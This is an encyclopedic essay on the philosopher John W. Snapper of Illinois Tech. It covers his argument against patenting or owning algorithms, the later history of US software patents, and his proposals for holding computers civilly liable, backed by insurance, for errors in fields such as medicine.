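# John W. Snapper: philosopher of computing, law and ethics at the Illinois Institute of Technology

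## Career at the Illinois Institute of Technology and its ethics center

John W. "Jack" Snapper is an American philosopher who spent his whole academic career at the Illinois Institute of Technology (IIT, or Illinois Tech), a private research university in Chicago, where he is now associate professor emeritus. He was among the first academic philosophers to work on computer ethics, the study of moral and policy questions about making and using computers. From 1981 he wrote about computers and the law, above all about whether anyone may own the method a program follows and whether the law should ever hold a computer liable for a mistake. He later wrote on privacy, computers in medicine, and plagiarism.

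Snapper majored in philosophy at Princeton and took his doctorate in the same subject at the University of Chicago. The fullest account of his career after that is a 2019 profile in *Big Picture*, an Illinois Tech college magazine, for which Linsey Maughan interviewed him less than a month before he retired. He had written his dissertation on the foundations of mathematics, the study of what numbers and sets are and what makes a proof sound. But at Illinois Tech, "the dean wanted somebody doing scholarship relating to computer technology," he told her, and in 1980 the hot issues in that area concerned software and intellectual property.

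The move was perhaps smaller than it sounds. Snapper's 1981 paper is about algorithms, and logicians working on the foundations of mathematics in the 1930s, including Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, first gave the word "algorithm" an exact meaning. Someone with Snapper's background would probably have encountered algorithms as mathematical objects well before he encountered them as commercial products.

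He also did some programming. He joined researchers in natural language processing, who were trying to get computers to respond to ordinary language. In 2019 he said bluntly that the approach they took in the 1980s and around 1990 does not work, and that later systems do something else. So he had first-hand experience of such failures when he wrote about machines that go wrong. He was more optimistic about software and property, and told Maughan that the old controversies had been resolved. That seems premature, since the US Supreme Court did not decide Google v. Oracle, a long dispute over Google's copying of part of the Java programming interface, until 2021.

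IIT gave Snapper tenure around 1985, and from then on he combined teaching with administration. For roughly twenty years he was an associate dean, first in the College of Science and Letters and then for undergraduate affairs. He also chaired the Faculty Council and the Undergraduate Studies Committee, directed the Camras scholars program, and served as interim chair of the Department of Humanities in the fall of 2018. Most of his awards were for work with students, including Advisor of the Year in 2000 and 2004, the Bauer Award for undergraduate teaching in 2001, and a college teaching award in 2017.

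Those duties may help explain Snapper's short bibliography. His faculty page, Illinois Tech's *John Snapper*, lists two co-edited books and five articles and chapters, the latest from 1998. It omits the 1981 paper on algorithms, a 1985 article on computer errors, and Snapper's *Ethics and the Management of Computer Technology* (1985), a four-page piece in the *Business and Professional Ethics Journal*. It also omits a chapter on plagiarism that he contributed to Himma and Tavani's *The Handbook of Information and Computer Ethics* (2008).

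The same faculty page lists four research interests: ethical issues in the software community, the philosophical foundations of property policy, the theory of the fine arts since 1900, and the history of philosophical skepticism from classical Greece to the present. He is a member of the International Society for Ethics and Information Technology (INSEIT), whose page *Snapper John* repeats the four interests. His published work on computing concerns software ethics and property, but his teaching moved over the years from software and intellectual property to classical philosophy and art theory, because he thought that students at a technical university gained most from something distinct from their professions. Asked what he was proudest of, he spoke of "an engineer or architect or mathematician who enjoys reading Cicero." He also makes drawings with inscriptions borrowed from philosophers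 and poets, and galleries in Chicago have shown them.

### The Center for the Study of Ethics in the Professions

Like Snapper, other philosophers at IIT changed their subject to suit an engineering school. In 1976 the university founded the Center for the Study of Ethics in the Professions (CSEP), by its own account the first interdisciplinary center devoted to ethics in the professions. The proposal came from the Commission on the Future of IIT, a group of 133 civic, business and professional leaders who worked with faculty and staff on the university's goals. Illinois Tech's *Big Picture* (2016) links the timing to Watergate and other scandals in government and business, and credits a donation from Fay Horton Sawyier, who taught philosophy at IIT from 1964 to 1988, with making the center possible.

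Robert Ladenson, an IIT philosopher who was there from the start, recalled in *Celebrating the Legacy of Vivian Weil* (2016) that engineers and scientists increasingly felt they were running into ethical problems in their research, teaching and jobs for which nothing in their education had prepared them. The people who set the center's early agenda therefore agreed to produce practical tools for working through these problems, and to create courses and workshops where students, teachers and professionals could use them. Between 1976 and 1978 they helped IIT faculty develop one of the first engineering ethics courses in the United States, which the university still teaches.

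The other founder, Vivian Weil, had come to IIT in 1972 with a doctoral thesis on action theory, the philosophical study of what it is to do something intentionally. Ladenson writes that Weil's academic interests shifted entirely when the center opened. She directed it from 1987 to 2014. Michael Davis, a philosopher and senior fellow at the center, told Illinois Tech Magazine that the center worked partly because it chose issues "that the university was very much interested in, like engineering ethics". The dean's request to Snapper in 1980 fits the same pattern, since IIT had room for philosophers but clearly preferred that some of them work on what its engineers were doing.

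In the summer of 1979 the center held a two-week workshop for about a dozen teachers of ethics and a similar number of engineers. Michael Pritchard, a philosopher from Western Michigan University who attended, describes it in *My Academic Engagement With Engineering Ethics* (2024). Gerald Dworkin, a well-regarded philosopher, gave a lecture on ethical relativism that Pritchard thought excellent. The first question came from an engineer, who said he had not understood a word of it. Dworkin had never mentioned how relativism might affect engineers, such as those working abroad where people take a different view of bribes.

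Cases worked better than lectures. Weil had the participants make up cases in small groups, and James Taylor, a civil engineer, supplied one that Pritchard used in his classes for more than 35 years. A young road engineer has money for new signals at one of two crossings. The city crossing carries 24,000 vehicles a day and has two deaths a year, while the rural crossing carries 6,000 and has one. Signals would halve the deaths at either. Most students pick the city at once, because signals there would save one life a year, compared with one every two years at the rural crossing. But the rural crossing has half the deaths on a quarter of the traffic, so each driver who passes through it runs twice the risk. Rural residents also pay for the roads, and might fairly ask why the money always goes where the numbers are biggest. Students can start discussing the case without any ethical theory,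 which suited Pritchard, who holds that theory has to prove useful before it belongs in discussions of engineering.

The center's projects also covered intellectual property protection for science and technology, national security restrictions on the spread of technical information, and research relationships between universities and industry. With support from the National Science Foundation, it organized a conference in Chicago in October 1985 on the ethical implications of trade secrecy and patents for science.

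Snapper worked on one of the subjects covered by the Center for the Study of Ethics in the Professions, but there is little written evidence of his connection with it. His 1981 paper on algorithms carries the center's mark, and he and Weil, who ran the center, edited *Owning scientific and technical information* (1989). The center's people page lists Sawyier and Weil as founders, but does not list Snapper as a founder, associated faculty member, emeritus or former fellow. The page describes the center as it is now, so it does not show what position he may have had there in the 1980s, but it gives no grounds for calling him a founder, fellow or associate.

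### Computer ethics around 1980

Computer ethics had had its name for about four years when the dean made his request, but its ideas were older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer and Information Ethics* credits Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, with founding the subject in books published between 1948 and 1963, where he wrote about unemployment, security and the responsibilities of people who build computers. Wiener did not think of himself as starting a branch of ethics, and few readers developed his ideas as one. The name came from Walter Maner, who taught medical ethics at Old Dominion University in Virginia and noticed in 1976 that his cases often became harder when computers were involved. He proposed a new field for problems that computers aggravate, transform or create, without knowing of Wiener's work on such questions. In 1978 he put together a "starter kit"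 for teachers, which was published as a monograph in 1980 and spread to colleges in America and elsewhere. The Encyclopedia's summary of the kit mentions privacy, computer crime, dependence on technology, codes of ethics and decisions made by computer. Snapper began with the ownership of programs, which the summary does not mention, and turned to computer decisions in 1985.

Maner's colleague Deborah Johnson doubted that computers had created any wholly new moral problems, though she granted that they gave old ones a new twist. Maner argued that some problems were new because analogies failed. We usually handle an unfamiliar problem by comparing it with a familiar one, and where no comparison fits, we have to find new principles. Philosophers argued about this for decades, and it bears directly on Snapper's subjects, since one can ask whether a program is just another invention or text, or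 whether the old categories of property fail when people apply them to it. Johnson, who edited an anthology with Snapper in the mid-1980s, writes in her foreword to Himma and Tavani that the scholarly field emerged in the late 1970s and early 1980s and that philosophers made their first contributions in the 1980s. In 1985 Terrell Bynum gathered early philosophical papers in a special issue of the journal *Metaphilosophy*, and Johnson published her textbook *Computer Ethics*. A philosopher who wrote on software in 1981 therefore had very little philosophical literature to answer or draw on, but he could draw on the law, which had its own vocabulary.

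### Algorithms, property and liability

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps for solving a problem. To find a name in a printed telephone directory, for example, a person can open the book in the middle, see whether the name comes earlier or later in the alphabet, ignore the half that cannot contain it, and repeat the process with the other half. A programmer can write these steps in a form that a machine can run, called a program.

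Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. A cookbook writer can stop a rival from reprinting her pages, but not from baking her cake and explaining in his own words how he did it.

A patent is a temporary exclusive right to an invention, which a government grants in return for a published description of how the invention works. Someone who patents a new corkscrew can stop everyone else from making it, including a person who invented the same design independently. Once the patent expires, anyone may build the corkscrew from the published description.

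A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects because its holder keeps it secret. If an employee of a soft drink company sells the recipe to a competitor, the company can sue, but it has no legal claim against a competitor who buys a bottle and works out the recipe by experiment.

In the directory search example, the extent of protection depends on whether a court applies copyright, trade secrecy or patent law. Copyright would cover one programmer's text but leave others free to write up the same steps afresh. Trade secrecy would protect the steps only until somebody else thought of them, which would not take long here. A patent, if the law allowed one, would bar everyone else from using the method until the patent expired, so patents raise most sharply the question of whether anyone can own an algorithm.

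People are legally liable for a harm when the law requires them to pay or otherwise make up for it, and morally responsible for what they have done when they can fittingly be praised or blamed for it. The two often go together, as when a drunk driver hits a cyclist, but not always. If a bakery's driver carelessly dents a parked car while making deliveries, the bakery's owner will usually have to pay, even if she chose the driver carefully and is not to blame. A stranger who watches a child drown in a shallow pond deserves severe blame, yet in most American states he would legally owe the parents nothing. Courts also hold companies liable and make them pay for the damage without first deciding whether a company has a conscience.

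## The 1981 argument against owning algorithms

Snapper read *Ownership of Computer Programs* (1981) at the University of Michigan on December 9 of that year. In it, he accepts that software companies need some legal protection. Adapting an existing program for a new client usually costs far less than writing a new one, so there is a ready market for copies, and he says that people in the business were often offered pirated ones. But he argues that nobody should own the algorithm, which is usually what makes a new program valuable.

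### Free thought against property

Snapper begins with a story, which he admits is false, that Newton kept the calculus to himself so that rivals could not make discoveries as easily as he did. Such secrecy would have held science back, but a legal right to the calculus would have been worse, because a prosecutor could then have told a defendant not to think along lines reserved to Newton. Such a right would violate Snapper's principle of free thought, under which the law may not bar anyone from any way of thinking or reasoning.

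If programs are essentially algorithms, everyone must be free to solve problems by following them. That leaves three unattractive options: give up free thought, redefine programs so that they are not essentially algorithms, or stop treating programs as property. Snapper mostly takes the third, though he spends much of the paper checking whether some version of the second would work.

Snapper personally regards free thought as a constitutional right. The US Constitution doesn't mention it, but it doesn't mention privacy either, and the Supreme Court had found a right to privacy in the "penumbra" of the listed rights. He concedes that no court had recognized a right to free thought and that defending one would take a long argument, which he does not give. He says that treating free thought as a social policy is enough for his purposes. This concession weakens his position more than he admits,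 because legislatures routinely trade one policy off against another, while he writes that free thought "overrides all else in this discussion."

On the other side he puts an idea from John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher who held that people come to own things by working on them. Writing a program is work, and Snapper feels some pull toward rewarding it with property, although Locke was thinking about land. There is also a utilitarian case, which points both ways, since profits encourage research and exclusive rights stop other researchers from building on the results. He says only that the law should strike a balance, and leaves the details to others. (Deborah Johnson wrote on program ownership in 1985, and Snapper returned to property in essays of the 1990s.)

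### Trade secrets and copyright

Snapper likes trade secret law least. "It does everything wrong," he writes. Unlike patent law, it rewards companies for hiding what they know, and it sets a strict standard for secrecy. Researchers who discuss a project in the company cafeteria, where colleagues outside the project can hear them, may lose their claim to a secret.

He also objects to treating a leak as theft. Unlike the owner of a stolen car, a company whose sorting method is taken still has it. He puts little weight on this difference, because the company can still lose the income, and cares more about the remedies. A court that treats the leak as theft can order a competitor to hand over its profits from the method and stop using it, without first deciding whether anyone can own a method. Judges in patent cases had at least argued about that question, and he thinks trade secret law should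 not step in where patent law hesitates.

Snapper would treat the leak as an intrusion instead. An illegal wiretap is a crime even if the eavesdropper hears nothing useful. If courts handled software espionage the same way, they could punish the spy without deciding who owns the information. Failed attempts would then count as offenses. But a competitor who succeeded would pay a fine and keep the profits, and Snapper wonders whether some companies would accept the fine. The proposal fits wiretapping better than it fits the case of an employee who learns a method honestly at work and takes it to a new job. She has not intruded on anyone, and though she may have broken a promise, that is a matter of contract, where Snapper has other doubts.

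Copyright bothers Snapper less because it protects so little. Merely changing FORTRAN's WRITE to BASIC's PRINT would be plagiarism, much like a close translation of a novel. But FORTRAN and LISP have such different structures that moving a program from one to the other can require rebuilding it, and he says copyright must allow this.

Snapper reasons that a program is what logicians call an effective definition, meaning that it specifies every step exactly enough to be carried out without judgment. He infers that any adequate description of an algorithm must also be an effective definition, and therefore a program. A critic can describe a novel's plot without writing another novel, but on this view nobody can fully state an algorithm without writing another program. A copyright that covered every version of a program would therefore cover every way of stating its algorithm. Copyright is acceptable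 only because it leaves other versions free, which is also why it gives programmers less than they want.

Many people in the field seem to have been content with something like this. Samuelson's *Should Program Algorithms Be Patented?* (1990) describes a survey of 667 people at a 1989 conference on human-computer interaction. They overwhelmingly supported copyright in program code, but strongly opposed copyright or patents for a program's "look and feel" and for most of its other aspects.

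### Patents and long division

Patents look more promising because they stop people from making a corkscrew but not from reading or talking about its design. Snapper thinks software blurs this distinction. If a full description of a program is itself a program, an applicant who describes the invention has already made an example of it. The Patent Office would not accept a corkscrew as the definition of a corkscrew, because nobody could tell which other corkscrews the patent covered, and he thinks it should refuse programs as definitions for the same reason.

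He finds a better objection in the mental steps doctrine, a former rule of US patent law that barred patents on processes a person can carry out entirely in the mind. His example is long division, which he describes as starting from a low guess and adding smaller and smaller increments. To divide 22 by 7, a person starts with 3, because three sevens are 21, which leaves 1. One tenth of 7 is 0.7, which fits into 1, but two tenths is too much, so the answer grows to 3.1 with 0.3 left over. Adding four hundredths uses up 0.28, which brings the answer to 3.14 and leaves 0.02. Adding two thousandths uses up 0.014, which brings it to 3.142 and leaves 0.006.

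Each step takes a little multiplication and a subtraction. A well-trained ten-year-old could go on as long as she liked if she could remember all the numbers, but in practice she needs pencil and paper. Snapper says that she is still thinking when she writes the numbers down, and quotes Wittgenstein on the activity that "is performed by the hand, when we think by writing." He holds that "what can be thought cannot be owned," and applies this to every program, because any algorithm breaks down into steps this small. Only a lack of time and ink prevents a person from working through a payroll program by hand, and he does not see how such a limit could make the method patentable.

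Snapper argues that this does not rule out all patents, even though a chemist can also go through a synthesis in her head. The chemist gets no chemical by doing so, whereas a child who does long division in her head gets the quotient, because thinking through an algorithm is carrying it out.

A patent lawyer could try to get around this by claiming the method only "when run on a digital computer," or by claiming the programmed computer as a new machine. Snapper thinks these distinctions are close to sophistry and misdescribe what is new. The first person to defrost a refrigerator with a hair dryer found a new use for an old machine. But people build computers to run programs, so running a new program on a computer is its intended use. Calling the programmed computer a better machine is like calling "a car with gas in it" an improvement on a car without gas.

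The comparison is not quite fair, because every tank of gas makes a car do the same thing, while a new program can make a computer do something no computer has done before. A player piano with a new roll of music is a closer comparison. Nobody would call it a new piano, but the roll is new and can be moved to another piano. This is Snapper's point, since the algorithm is the removable part of a programmed computer.

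### Diamond v. Diehr

Nine months before Snapper's talk, the Supreme Court had ruled in favor of two inventors whose process used a computer, and the trade press had announced that software was now patentable. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Diamond v. Diehr* (1981) concerned a press for molding synthetic rubber, which comes out badly if it cures for too long or not long enough. An established formula, the Arrhenius equation, gives the right time:

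ln v = CZ + x

Here v is the total cure time, Z is the temperature of the mold, C is a constant for the batch of rubber and x is a constant for the shape of the mold. With made-up constants of C = −0.02 and x = 5.3, a mold at 150 degrees needs about 10 minutes and a mold at 145 degrees about 11. Manufacturers knew the formula but could not be sure of the temperature, because the press cooled unpredictably whenever they opened it for loading. Diehr and Lutton's process measured the temperature inside the press repeatedly, typically every ten seconds. A computer kept recalculating the cure time and opened the press when that much time had passed.

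Justice Rehnquist, writing for five justices, held that this was a process for curing rubber, a kind of industrial process that patents had long covered. Others could still use the equation unless they combined it with all the other steps. He added that a formula on its own remained unpatentable, and that an applicant could not avoid this rule by limiting the formula to one technology.

Justice Stevens, writing for the four dissenters, replied that the chemistry, the temperature sensors and the automatic opening were all familiar, so Diehr and Lutton had found only a better way to calculate a number. He saw no important difference from Parker v. Flook (1978), in which the Court had refused a patent on a method for recalculating an "alarm limit" during a chemical process. Two commentators he cited had rewritten Diehr's claim in the format of Flook's, as a method of calculating the cure time,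 and concluded that even the lower court would probably have rejected it in that form.

Stevens also wrote that before 1968, the mental steps doctrine and related rules would probably have blocked a patent on almost any program. By his account, the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, which then heard appeals from the Patent Office, abandoned the doctrine between 1968 and 1970. In 1969 the court also held that a computer with a new program was physically a new machine, a theory that Snapper credits to a district court.

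Snapper sides with the dissent, but says that all nine justices accepted his general theory and disagreed only about what Diehr and Lutton had claimed. This reading has considerable support, since Stevens said that he would have voted for the patent if he had read the claims as the majority did. But Snapper's argument depends on treating every program as an algorithm in the unpatentable sense, and the majority did not accept that. Rehnquist defined an algorithm narrowly, as a "procedure for solving a given type of mathematical problem," and left open whether broader step-by-step procedures might be patentable. Stevens wanted the Court to treat "algorithm" and "computer program" as synonyms. When Snapper says that only the algorithm is innovative, he sets aside the old parts of the claim and judges only what is new, which the majority also refused to do. So the trade press was right that the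 decision had left more room for software patents.

Snapper does allow some protection. His case against patents relies on computers being versatile, so it does not apply to a machine whose program is in a permanent memory chip and that can only play chess, say, or edit text. Two such machines with different programs are different machines, and perhaps their makers can patent them. Copyright also protects programs better in practice than in theory. A system of a hundred thousand lines is as long as a short Tolstoy novel, and rewriting it without copying would be an immense job. Most businesses used COBOL, so a legal translation into another language might have been useless to them.

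Contracts are harder for Snapper to deal with. A contract cannot turn something into property if nobody can own it, just as a person cannot sell himself into slavery, so his argument seems to undermine software contracts too. But a company could process its clients' data for a fee without letting them see the program, and then nobody would need to decide who owned the algorithm. Snapper does not pursue the matter further, and admits that it gives critics a way to attack his discussion of trade secrets.

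### Two disputed steps

Whether every adequate description of an algorithm is a program depends on what counts as adequate. Programmers often start with a description looser than a program. Nimmer and Krauthaus, in *Software Technology Infringement*, describe an ideal development cycle in which the algorithm, an idea for solving a task, comes before even an outline of the program. The directions for searching a telephone directory by halves are clear enough for a person, but no computer in 1981 could have run them, since they omit what to do if the name is missing.

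Snapper's partial answer is that an adequate flowchart is already a program in concept, and that machines might soon read flowcharts. But if a program is anything from which a competent reader can work out the steps, his conclusion becomes true almost by definition. It is also a much weaker objection to patents than to copyright. A broad enough copyright would forbid people to write the algorithm down, whereas a patent on a process forbids them to carry it out, and printing a program in a patent file does not do that.

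A patent can also print a program outside its claims, the part that states what others may not do. Jeffrey Kohler's patent on a web-conferencing system that lets people rewind a live meeting includes some of the system's source code in its explanation of the invention. In January 2026 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that he could not patent what he had claimed, partly because the claims did not describe how the system achieved its goal. Miller (2026), counsel for Kohler's company, complains in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that the court never mentioned the code. Snapper had assumed that the program would appear in the claim itself. But a claim that describes a goal in general terms may block many algorithms besides the one the inventor printed, which gives someone with Snapper's concerns a different reason to object.

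The other disputed step is from running a method to thinking it through. If a patent covers a method only when a computer performs it, the child may still work through the method with her pencil. Most people who run programs also don't follow the steps themselves, as when a clerk prints the payroll without reasoning through the deductions.

Snapper's best reply is implicit in what he says about pencil and paper. If paper can aid thought, so can a computer. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough for any map, using a computer to check nearly 2,000 cases. A patent on their method would have restricted a mathematical argument that nobody could realistically complete by hand. This seems a good reason to exempt reasoning and research from software patents, but it is a weaker reason to let a rival payroll company use a patented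 method for free. Snapper's exception for chips weakens his argument further. If a patent on the chess machine leaves everyone free to think through its algorithm, so should a patent on an ordinary computer running the same algorithm.

### Software patents since 1981

For some time the courts ruled as the trade press had expected. The Congressional Research Service's *Patent-Eligible Subject Matter Reform* (2026) says that in the 1990s the Federal Circuit read the exceptions for abstract ideas and laws of nature so narrowly that they rarely prevented a patent. From 2010 the Supreme Court widened them again. The most important case for software is Alice v. CLS Bank (2014), in which the Court rejected a patent on a method of carrying out financial transactions by computer.

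Under the test that courts now use, a judge first decides whether the claim is directed to an abstract idea, a law of nature or a natural phenomenon. If it is not, the invention is eligible for a patent. If it is, the judge looks for an "inventive concept" that adds something more. Carrying out an abstract idea on an ordinary computer does not count.

That last rule closely resembles Snapper's remark about the car with gas in it. Something like the mental steps doctrine has also returned, since an inventor now risks losing a patent if a court or examiner classes the invention as a mental process. But the Court did not adopt the argument from free thought. It worried that one patent might stop other people from using an idea they need for their own work, which is closer to the utilitarian balance that Snapper left to others. The Court also never banned software patents outright.

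The results are hard to predict. In July 2026 the Federal Circuit revived part of a suit against Amazon over digital picture frames (Esfandiari, *CAFC Partially Reverses Ineligibility Ruling on Digital Picture Frame Patents*, 2026), but in September it rejected claims on a way of calculating profitability. The Patent Office has been friendlier since it issued new guidance in 2019, but the guidance does not bind the courts, so an inventor can win a patent from the office and later lose it in court. USAA, a financial services company, lost patents on depositing checks by phone that had supported verdicts of $222.9 million against PNC Bank. In May the Supreme Court declined to hear USAA's challenge to the Alice test (Bloomberg Law, *High Court Passes On USAA Bid to Save Check Deposit Patents*, 2026), and it turned down two more petitions on November 16 (Brachmann, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions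 Challenging Federal Circuit's Section 101 Analysis*, 2026).

Congress could change the rule by passing the Patent Eligibility Restoration Act, which would replace the exceptions that judges have created with a fixed list of exclusions (Donaldson 2026, *Is the 4th Time a Charm?*). The list includes a mathematical formula that is not part of a useful process or product, and a mental process that takes place solely in the human mind. Snapper's long division example shows how narrow the second exclusion might be, because a child who writes down her remainders may not be dividing "solely" in her mind. Many useful algorithms would become eligible for patents once they ran on a computer, but adding a computer to an essentially financial or business process would still not make it eligible.

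In testimony for a Senate hearing on July 14, Lee (2026) defended the existing limits as a founding feature of the patent system and argued that without them patents would obstruct innovation. Several senators at the hearing wanted to pass the bill soon, but Donaldson thought passage in the next Congress was more realistic. The bill was still a proposal in mid-November.

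## Whether the law should hold a computer liable, 1985 to 1998

In October 1985, four years after his paper on algorithms and the ownership of programs, Snapper published "Responsibility for Computer-Based Errors", on who should be liable when a program gives a wrong answer. The seven-page paper appeared in Terrell Bynum's special issue of *Metaphilosophy*. Bruce Sesnovich (1986), in *Computer Ethics*, reviewed the issue for a newsletter of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility. He reported that Snapper drew on Aristotle and asked whether lawmakers would be wise to make a machine "legally liable for harm."

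According to the fullest report of the argument, in an early version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Snapper was concerned with computers that are well designed and work properly but still make errors. For example, a program that suggests diagnoses might be right in 98 cases out of 100, which is better than the doctors who use it. One of the two patients it misdiagnoses gets the wrong treatment and is harmed. The programmers tested the program thoroughly, the hospital installed it correctly, and the doctor had good reason to trust it. The patient would normally have to prove that somebody was careless, and perhaps nobody was.

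The same problem arises with machine learning. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022), Cooper, Laufer and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detection system with an expected accuracy of 94 percent. As long as the system performs as promised, its developers can describe each wrong diagnosis as one of the expected six percent, which doesn't help the misdiagnosed patient.

### Choice without regret

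Snapper argued that computers are capable of deliberate choice, though he took seriously the objection that a computer should not be liable because its decisions are really the programmer's. Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* offers some support for his view, because it describes deliberation as working out how to reach an end that is already settled. A doctor deliberates about how to heal, not whether to. The designers of a diagnostic program settle its end in much the same way, and the program then compares possible answers for a patient they have never heard of.

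Snapper did not think this made computers morally responsible. He argued that they cannot have the right attitude toward their decisions, such as regret, so their decisions are not voluntary. A doctor who learns that she prescribed the wrong drug may regret it, but a program can take in the same correction without caring about the patient. Snapper may have had in mind Aristotle's remarks on people who do harm through ignorance. Aristotle says that those who are sorry afterwards acted involuntarily, but he says of those who are not sorry only that they did not act voluntarily.

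The two halves of this argument fit together awkwardly. Aristotle says that children and animals act voluntarily without choosing, but he counts every choice as voluntary, whereas Snapper's computer makes choices that are not voluntary. Snapper could reply that he borrowed only Aristotle's account of how deliberation proceeds and left out the desire that Aristotle also includes in choice. This idea of choice requires less than Aristotle's, but it is probably enough for a civil court that wants to know which decision led to the injury.

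William Bechtel, whose article followed Snapper's in the same issue, went further. He argued that a computer could have intentions, and that a system that adapted its responses to its environment would seem to have everything we look for in people when we hold them responsible. Yorick Wilks, in *Responsible Computers?* (1985), similarly discussed how people might apply blame and punishment to computers. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn later denied that computers have intentions, relying on John Searle's argument that a machine can manipulate symbols without understanding them.

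Snapper's best reply to Bechtel is that a program can adapt without feeling regret. A program that lowers its recommended dose after a bad result has corrected an error, but that is no reason to think it minds having hurt someone. Snapper also doesn't need to win this argument, because he was concerned only with legal liability.

Bechtel's later work even gives Snapper's proposal some support. In *Responsibility and Decision Making in the Era of Neural Networks*, Bechtel (1996) considers the philosopher Larry May's suggestion that designers who build unpredictable systems are like people who get drunk, and should answer for whatever follows. Bechtel prefers to compare them to the parents of grown children, whom we do not blame for their children's crimes if they did their best to raise them well. If he is right, a patient harmed by a carefully designed program can blame only the program,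 which has no money to compensate the patient.

### Insuring a program

Snapper proposed an insurance plan, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computing and Moral Responsibility* likens to the malpractice insurance that doctors buy. The plan would allow courts to hold computers liable in civil law but not in criminal law, and would cover any reparations or fines the courts ordered. Rising premiums would give the people paying them a reason to improve the system. Leaving out criminal law makes sense if computers cannot be blamed, because punishment, unlike compensation, normally presupposes blame.

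These invented figures show how the plan might work. A program recommends drug doses for 20,000 patients a year. About one recommendation in 10,000 causes serious harm, and courts award an average of $250,000. The insurer therefore expects two claims a year, costing $500,000, and adds 20 percent for its own expenses and profit. The premium is $600,000, or $30 a patient.

One patient suffers kidney damage after the program recommends too high a dose. In the simplest version of the plan, she sues the program and has to show that its recommendation injured her, but not that anyone was careless. The court awards her $250,000 and the insurer pays. If the insurer comes to expect three claims a year instead of two, it will raise the premium to $900,000, or $45 a patient. A repair that halved the errors would then cut the premium to $450,000. The people paying the premium could spend $300,000 on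 the repair and recover the money in eight months.

In practice the incentive would be weaker. A program that averages two claims a year will, by chance, have three or more in about one year out of three. The insurer would have to wait several years, or examine the program itself, to find out whether it had become more dangerous. *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System* (2023) proposes adjusting premiums to what the insurer knows about a system's uncertainty. It also discusses moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else will pay.

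The Encyclopedia's account doesn't say who buys the insurance, which also matters. A hospital that pays the premium can switch to another program, but usually cannot rewrite the one it has. The maker can rewrite it, but in 1985 American makers had little malpractice liability to insure against. In 1979 a federal court had declined to recognize "computer malpractice" in Chatlos Systems v. National Cash Register, although it held the company liable for breach of contract. Tobey found in *Software Malpractice in the Age of AI* (2018) that American courts had almost universally rejected the idea since the start of the computer age. Snapper's plan would have needed new legislation, but this doesn't refute him, because he was asking how lawmakers should write the law.

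A more basic difficulty is that insurance can achieve most of this without making the machine liable. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) recommends liability insurance for AI systems that give legal advice. It addresses the problem Snapper saw, that a system can be reliable overall and still leave a few users to bear the full cost of its mistakes. The premiums would also change with the quality of the service. But the companies that provide the advice, rather than the computer, would share the risk with their insurers.

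Snapper could answer that an injured person often doesn't know which company to sue. The dosing program may contain code from three firms and run on a fourth firm's machine, with settings the hospital chose. If she can sue the program, she has one defendant, and the companies can argue among themselves about the premium. Maritime law provides a precedent, since it allows some claimants to sue a ship rather than its owner. A court can sell the ship to pay them, but a program that has just injured someone may be worth nothing, so Snapper's plan depends on insurance.

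### The people behind the computer

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher who wrote about accountability in computing in the 1990s, thought people were already too ready to blame the machine and, once they had one explanation for an injury, tended to overlook what the people involved did. Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues recall that she compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting. In 1989 the philosopher John Ladd dismissed the idea that technological systems could be morally responsible as "anthropomorphic nonsense."

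Snapper agreed with them about moral responsibility, but holding a computer liable might still distract attention from the people at fault. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, and three of them died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's newer entry of the same title, *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), lists software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims about reliability and inadequate investigation of earlier accidents among the causes. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she tended to ignore them. If an insurer had paid the first patients on the machine's behalf, the manufacturer might have been under even less pressure to find out what was wrong.

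Snapper could say that the Therac-25 was badly designed and so falls outside his proposal. But someone has to establish whether a system was well designed, which means asking the same questions about the people who built it. That would make suing the machine much less convenient.

Snapper has a better reply in Nissenbaum's own advice to keep accountability separate from liability to compensate. An insurer could pay the patient promptly while a regulator investigated the manufacturer. Ladd also pointed out that holding one person responsible does not excuse everyone else, and holding a machine liable might not excuse them either. Nissenbaum preferred strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, for defective consumer software and software that greatly affects people's lives. Where an injured person can identify the producer, this seems simpler than Snapper's plan, and it leaves a human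 organization answerable in court.

### Computers in the clinic

Snapper returned to the subject in *Responsibility for Computer-Based Decisions in Health Care*, a chapter in Goodman's *Ethics, Computing, and Medicine* (1998). The chapter opens with the "intelligent machines" that doctors were using to assess and monitor patients, search the medical literature and interpret laboratory results. According to the editor's summary, the computer in Snapper's model is an agent that people can hold responsible for certain kinds of errors. Snapper argued for spreading responsibility more widely and giving computers some of the duties, in the hope that clinicians would use them more where appropriate.

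In 1985, rising premiums were supposed to make people improve their systems, whereas the 1998 model was also meant to encourage doctors to use them. A doctor who expects to pay for every mistake the program makes has a reason not to use it, even if it would reduce mistakes overall. If the program carries part of the responsibility, she risks less by using it.

According to the summary, Snapper's model also avoids puzzles about what caused a harm and which risks were foreseeable. These questions often decide American negligence claims. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed her a duty and breached it, that the breach caused her injury and was closely enough connected to it, and that she suffered damage.

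*Diffused responsibility* (2022) describes a case that would test the model. An AI system recommends surgery instead of radiotherapy for a cancer patient, although the patient's general health makes surgery dangerous. The doctor follows the recommendation and the patient suffers serious harm. The doctor may have disagreed but given way because the system had always been right before. Under a model like Snapper's, a court could hold the system responsible for the bad recommendation and the doctor responsible for following it against her own judgment.

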